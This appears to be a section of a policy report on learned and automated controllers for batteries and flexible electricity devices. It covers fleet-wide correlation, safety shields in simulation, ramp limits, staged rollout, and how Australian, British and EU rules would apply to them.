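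Giving devices different thresholds does not always solve the problem. It works well at 50.2 Hz because each generator that switches off lowers the frequency, so the next is less likely to have to switch off. When voltage was high in Virginia and Spain, each disconnection instead pushed it closer to the next threshold.

Suppose three groups of data centres disconnect when voltage is 7, 8 and 9 percent above normal. If each group's disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 percentage points, the first group triggers the second, and the second triggers the third. If each raises it by half a point, the cascade can stop after the first group. Spreading the thresholds therefore helps only if the voltage rise from each group is small compared with the gap to the next threshold. Otherwise the rule has to change so that devices stay connected for longer or respond in a way that helps correct the voltage.

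### Would learned controllers act more alike?

Direct evidence on whether AI controllers would act together is hard to find, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The variation between Ju and Crozier's sites suggests that training on local conditions makes controllers less alike. But the Australian batteries that rebid at similar times shared bidding software, and a shared learned model could plausibly have the same effect.

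Even a weak correlation matters in a large fleet. Suppose an aggregator controls N home batteries, the output of each typically strays σ kilowatts from its average, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The typical swing of the whole fleet is

σ × √(N + N × (N − 1) × ρ)

With 10,000 batteries and σ = 2 kW:

| Correlation between batteries | Typical swing of the fleet |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.2 MW |
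| 0.1 | 6.3 MW |
| 1 (identical) | 20 MW |

If learned controllers lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.1, they would look very different from one another, but the fleet would still swing about a third as much as if they were identical. They would have to be almost independent to restore the benefit of randomness.

Varied behavior among devices on ordinary days is also weak evidence that they will behave differently from one another in an emergency. Severe disturbances are rare, so training data may contain few or none of them. If a supplier installs one trained model at thousands of sites, all the copies could respond to an unfamiliar voltage in the same wrong way. Separately trained models would probably make more varied mistakes, but one shared model is cheaper to build and test.

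Learning would not affect some of the equipment. An inverter's built-in protection can disconnect a battery regardless of what the scheduling program has decided. A fleet of batteries with sophisticated, varied controllers could therefore still disconnect together at a shared voltage limit.

Remote software updates could make shared faults easier to fix but also easier to create. If Germany's solar systems had accepted them, manufacturers could have changed the 50.2 Hz setting without hundreds of thousands of site visits. But a remote update could also spread a bad setting overnight. The Hornsdale battery apparently lost some of its ability to respond to disturbances after one such update, and a supplier that updates its whole fleet at once could cause the same fault at every site before anyone notices. Updating a few sites first would limit the damage only if somebody also tested how they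 respond to a disturbance, because faulty equipment can seem to work normally until one occurs.

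## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Engineers and regulators have proposed many safeguards, such as trying out an update on a few sites first. Simulations support some of them, mainly those that keep voltages and line flows within limits. Evidence from real fleets is scarce, and existing rules deal better with faulty orders than with shared software, overshoot or lawful re-trading.

### Hard limits outside the learned policy

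A designer can put a separate program, called a *shield*, between a learned policy and the equipment without changing the policy. The shield checks each action and replaces any that would break a limit. In *CommonPower* (2024), a software framework for grid control, the shield can substitute the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the hypothetical northern battery's policy proposes discharging 50 MW and the line has room for only 30 MW, the battery discharges 30 MW.

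Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. It simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked any that would load a line above 98 percent of its limit. Malik then removed a line from a small network and ran each controller 20 times, for up to 200 steps:

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
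|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-layer controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the two-layer version, the policy chose from a short list of simple network changes.

The shield tripled survival, but on its own it did not keep the lines within their limits. According to the paper's appendix, it replaced a blocked action with doing nothing. A hard limit holds only if some available action satisfies it, and doing nothing does not help when the loss of one line has already overloaded another. This probably explains the 114 percent figure.

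The shield did not reduce performance in normal conditions. Average reward rose from 1,820 to 2,412, partly because the runs lasted longer, but reward per step also rose by 16 percent. On a larger network, however, the policy also survived every run without the shield, with peak loading of 88 percent against 87 percent for the full system. The study is weak evidence because it gives no margins of error and its text still contains a note about replacing the charts.

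Shields also have a practical drawback because telling safe actions from unsafe ones takes detailed knowledge of the system, as *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) points out. The northern battery's owner, for example, does not know how much spare capacity the line has, although NESO does.

A shield can enforce only the limits someone wrote down. The solver that moved the Belgian price in the seventh minute did not break any physical limit, and neither did the two operators who cut back from 40 to 30 MWh.

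### Penalties that adjust during training

Many researchers build the limits into training instead. The learner maximises

reward − λ × (violations − allowance)

and the training program raises λ whenever violations exceed the allowance. This removes the need to guess a penalty weight in advance, but somebody still has to choose the allowance. The method also controls violations only on average, in the situations the simulator contains.

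Three studies from 2026 report good results in simulation:

- *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) trained controllers for car-charging stations that could see only part of the network. Voltage violations fell by about 45 percent and energy cost by up to 10.7 percent.
- Huang, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*, had the learner estimate voltage problems and line overloads separately. Their main measure of voltage violation was up to 80.5 percent lower than with other methods, at a competitive operating cost.
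- *Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling* (2026) reports almost no violations, and every car left with the charge it needed.

In all three studies, the researchers compared their own method with competing ones, and "up to" gives the most favourable comparison. A 45 percent reduction also leaves more than half of the violations. A high reward is not enough to show that a method is safe, because in the vehicle-to-grid study two established safe-learning methods often earned high rewards while severely breaking the limits.

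A test can also be too easy to reveal differences between controllers. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, every method had zero or almost zero voltage violations under ordinary conditions. When the researchers narrowed the permitted band from 6 percent either side of normal voltage to 4 percent, without changing any of the schedules, they could see which controllers had been running close to the limit. A conventional fixed rule's violation score rose from 0 to 5.97.

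### Adding the missing cost to the objective

An objective that includes the network's costs can prevent problems that a voltage limit would miss. The northern battery earned £2,000 more by selling its 100 MWh at 17:00, when the line was full, than it would have at 21:00. A charge of more than £20 per MWh for exporting behind a full line would make 21:00 more profitable, and any ordinary optimiser would then sell at that time.

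*Risk-Aware Multi-Market Scheduling of Virtual Power Plants with Dynamic Network Tariffs* (2026) includes network charges and imbalance costs in its objective. But the network charge varies by time and applies only to power drawn from the grid, so it would not deter the northern battery's export.

*Forecast and Model Predictive Control of Distributed Energy Resource Aggregators* (2026) adds a penalty for sudden changes, proportional to the square of each change in power. One jump of 50 MW incurs a penalty of 2,500 units, while five steps of 10 MW incur 500 in total. An optimiser would therefore spread out its response, which helps prevent overshoot.

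Giving an agent a better objective usually costs somebody money. *When Agents Meet Electric Bus Fleet Operations* (2026) simulated an aggregator that sets charging prices for an electric bus operator. In one price shock, the bus operator paid €248 when the aggregator maximised its own profit and €132 when it used an objective based on the buses' operation. The aggregator earned less under the second objective in all fourteen scenarios. A firm has little reason to switch objectives unless a rule or a price compensates it.

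### Testing a fleet instead of a device

A useful test would run many copies of the controller in a simulated market where the price responds to them after a realistic delay, because a test of one battery cannot reveal overshoot. It would also include competitors' fleets, a sudden power station failure and a false price.

Bruninx and colleagues' Belgian simulation shows that researchers can do much of this testing with public data. Published cases of suppliers doing it before releasing a product are hard to find. Suppliers also do not know how their competitors' controllers work, so a system operator would be better placed to run the test if it could require every large supplier to submit a working copy of its controller.

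Existing rules for financial trading require less. *Resilience of trading systems*, the British version of an EU regulation, requires investment firms to test algorithms away from live trading and to check that they work properly with an exchange's systems. Each of the Belgian batteries could pass such a test, because the harm came from their combined response.

Staged release could provide some of the missing evidence. In the earlier model, a fleet with k = 1.5 swings ever more widely after a power station fails. A supplier that installs the new controller on a fifth of the fleet at a time would see the following:

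| Share of fleet updated | k | Steps for a swing to shrink to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 22 |
| 80% | 1.2 | Never |

A supplier that checks only whether the grid settles would pass the 60 percent stage and miss a clear warning, the jump in settling time from 5 steps to 22. Measuring settling time works only if a disturbance happens at each stage and the supplier waits for it. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind on real batteries.

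Checks after a software update are simpler. At Hornsdale, testing the controller with a simulated frequency drop after the update would probably have revealed the weaker response before the coal unit failed. Ofgem's *Long Duration Electricity Storage* (2026) proposes performance tests for subsidised storage at least every three years and after events such as major maintenance or modification. Whether a software update counts as a major modification could matter more than the three-year interval.

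### Ramp limits and safe fallbacks

A *ramp limit* caps how quickly equipment may change its output. The proposed Dutch limits range from 1 to 20 percent of capacity per minute.

The forty batteries from the earlier example have 2,000 MW between them and are responding to a shortage of 100 MW. If the signal that the shortage is over arrives two minutes late, a fleet without a ramp limit will have created a surplus of 1,900 MW. With a limit of 20 percent of capacity per minute, the fleet adds 400 MW a minute and overshoots by 800 MW. With a limit of 1 percent, it overshoots by 40 MW.

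The slower limit would seriously delay the response to an emergency. If a 1,000 MW power station failed, the fleet would need 50 minutes to replace it at 1 percent per minute, compared with 2.5 minutes at 20 percent. Ramp limits therefore suit responses to prices, but not fast frequency services. Random start delays and milder price formulas involve a similar compromise.

A controller also needs a fallback that changes output gradually when its data fail. If an aggregator's price feed fails while its batteries are discharging 300 MW, stopping them all at once has the same effect as losing a power station. Returning to a safe schedule over half an hour would reduce output by only 10 MW a minute.

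Rejecting implausible data is also difficult, because a filter that blocked Finland's false −€500 price would have ignored the real surplus of June 2025, when the country needed batteries to charge.

### Why people cannot review every bid

With an auction every five minutes, a person supervising ten Australian batteries would have 30 seconds per battery to check up to 20 energy price bands and the frequency services. By the time they finished, the software might have a newer forecast and a different bid.

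A reviewer with more time could still miss the problem. An offer of 40 MW at A$300 looks reasonable on its own, and Eschenbaum had to recalculate thousands of auctions to find signs that batteries were protecting other owners' profits. Human involvement doesn't always prevent obvious errors either, since a person sent the false Finnish bid.

People can more realistically approve the limits in advance, have the software block bids outside them, and examine a sample afterwards. That depends on good records of what the software did.

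### What the rules would have caught

Several regulators have addressed automated control since 2024. The table gives a judgement of whether each set of rules would have caught three of the problems described earlier, had it applied where they occurred:

| Rules | Status | Shared-software restraint | Overshoot | Lawful re-trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian bulletin | Guidance | Possibly | No | No |
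| British load control licence | Required from March 2028 | No | Possibly, for home devices | No |
| British conditions for long-duration storage | Draft | Possibly | No | No |
| EU duties for algorithmic traders | In force since May 2024 | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 | No | Unlikely | No |

The last column is the least surprising, because re-trading follows from the national price. NESO's plan to turn to storage last addresses re-trading more directly than any rule about software would.

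### Australia's bulletin on auto-bidding

The AER's bulletin of August 2026 comes closest to addressing shared software. In it, the AER expects bids made through an outside provider to be independent and to reflect each owner's equipment, portfolio and commercial aims. Owners should vet a provider before signing a contract, audit it regularly and track software updates. A provider involved in a breach may itself be liable.

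The bulletin also suggests recording the inputs, decision logic and output of each bid. Automatic logs would be enough, so this would be little extra work for owners.

Investigators could use such logs to identify a program that openly counted other customers' profits. The logs would be less useful if the restraint came from a modelling mistake, as in the earlier example of software that overestimated its effect on the price. The log would show the estimate, but an investigator would have to know it was wrong. An owner's audit would be even less likely to find the mistake, because the owner cannot see the other customers' bids.

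The bulletin has no legal force, although the market rules behind it do. Its suggestions on records will become binding only if the AER amends its rebidding guideline. A provider is liable only if there is a breach, and it is uncertain whether unintended restraint would be one.

### Two British licences

Britain is introducing a licence for firms that control household equipment such as car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) lists grid stability among the risks the licence should address. The government wants 10,000 to 12,000 MW of flexibility from consumers by 2030, at least five times the movement that NESO estimated during the swings of November 2025.

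The most relevant condition is the "load control check". The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) explains that a firm must assess how its instructions could affect the appliances and the wider electricity system, use trusted data, and look for irregularities.

This could catch overshoot within one large fleet but would struggle to catch it across several. Each of the forty operators could correctly conclude that its own 50 MW would help with a 100 MW shortage. Firms objected that they often cannot see network conditions or other companies' systems. The government replied that firms need only consider foreseeable risks and take reasonable steps, and it promised guidance.

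Firms that send control signals must also join the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for the transmission network. A shared ramp limit or a fleet test would fit naturally there, but the code has no specific duties for these firms yet. The government is leaving it to the bodies that run the codes to set those duties.

A planned exemption could leave a significant gap. It would cover control that benefits the consumer and is not a service to network operators or wholesale traders. An app that simply charges each car when its owner's tariff is cheapest might qualify, even though such apps can create a new peak at midnight. Ofgem will also treat a licence as granted if it has not processed the application within nine months, so a firm could receive a licence before its assessment is finished.

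The licence does not cover grid-scale batteries. Ofgem is drafting separate conditions for large long-duration storage, under a scheme in which consumers top up a project's revenue if it falls below a floor. In March 2026, Ofgem asked whether the conditions should include a standard for algorithmic optimisation. It was concerned about conflicts of interest, models that become less accurate over time, and hidden gaps between expected and achieved revenue. Possible evidence included comparisons with a benchmark, records of changes to the software, and summaries of tests on past data.

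Of the 21 responses Ofgem received, 15 opposed special rules for algorithms and 3 supported them. Ofgem's *Long duration electricity storage draft special licence conditions* (2026), published in July, therefore proposes none. Ofgem considers such rules disproportionate for now and thinks they could force firms to reveal commercial secrets. It relies instead on general reporting, audit and anti-gaming conditions. It expected to take final decisions in autumn 2026.

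The benchmark would have been the wrong test for many of the failures in earlier sections because it would show only whether the software earned as much as it should have. It might flag a battery that gave up profit to protect other owners, but a battery that re-traded successfully would score well. The draft conditions published in March also required owners to make reasonable efforts to maximise revenue, which would turn the proxy objective into a legal duty. That duty discourages owners from holding back power, but it gives them another reason to re-trade. Ofgem proposes no separate condition on re-trading because wider market reforms are already addressing it.

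### EU duties for algorithmic traders

Since May 2024, EU rules have required firms that trade energy with algorithms to have resilient systems, set effective limits and prevent erroneous orders. Firms must notify regulators and keep records for five years on how they develop and use the algorithms, according to ACM. The text published by Better Regulation also requires full testing, proper monitoring and a plan for system failures. The rules cover algorithms bought from outside suppliers, according to Nord Pool's *Market surveillance newsletter December 2024* (2024).

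These duties could prevent mistakes like the one in Finland, since a limit of ten times a firm's usual order would have blocked a bid 100 times the normal size. However, the error came before the new rules, and because a person sent the bid, a duty that applies only to algorithms might not have covered it.

The same rules are poorly suited to overshoot, because a battery that reacts to the imbalance price can depart from its schedule without placing an order that a limit could block. Shared software is also hard to cover, because each firm's records describe only its own trading. ACM has been studying algorithmic collusion separately.

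There is little public evidence that firms' controls work. All the traders ACM consulted for its 2024 study said they had procedures and limits, but ACM did not check those controls. In a December 2025 follow-up, ACM concluded that traders were reducing the risks but needed to improve further. ACER (2026) is adapting its market surveillance to algorithmic trading. It counted 453 suspected breaches under review in mid-2026, but that figure is not limited to algorithmic trading.

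### Which controllers the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, enable logging and human oversight, and make the systems accurate and robust. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

As adopted in 2024, the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health and safety. On that reading, most flexibility controllers fall outside the high-risk category:

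| Controller | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Inverter with a fixed 50.2 Hz cut-off | No, because it is not AI |
| Auto-bidder with a learned price forecast | No, because its purpose is trading |
| Learned policy that trades a battery | No, for the same reason |
| Learned controller that prevents line overloads | Yes |
| Learned shield that blocks unsafe actions | Yes |

A learned shield could therefore face stricter duties than the trading policy it supervises. A regulator might argue that any software controlling thousands of megawatts is a safety component, whatever its owner's purpose, because its failure could endanger people. Because of the postponement, nobody has to settle this question before late 2027.

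Even when a controller is clearly covered, the duties apply to each AI system separately, so they would catch overshoot only if the supplier's risk assessment considered how other firms' controllers would respond.

### Cost and lost flexibility

Some firms told Ofgem that the load control licence could materially reduce their revenue in its early years. Small firms would be affected most, because joining several industry codes takes about the same work whatever a firm's size. The government is considering treating them differently.

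The government's own consultation suggests lower costs. None of the 18 respondents to a question about the management and financial conditions identified significant costs from the core requirements, although they expected to spend more on oversight and reporting. Of the ten respondents who commented on the estimated cost of the cyber security rules, seven accepted the estimates and two thought them too low, but most of those who answered were large firms.

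The objection about commercial secrets is weaker when only the regulator sees the records. Under the AER's approach, a firm can give investigators a log of its software's decisions without publishing its trading strategy.

Lost flexibility is a more serious drawback. In the Belgian simulation, the first 200 MW of batteries cut balancing costs, and a ban on reacting to the imbalance price would have prevented that saving. A limit that tightened as the fleet grew could keep most of the saving, but the regulator would need to know how much equipment was reacting to the price. NESO cannot see most of Britain's small-scale equipment in real time.
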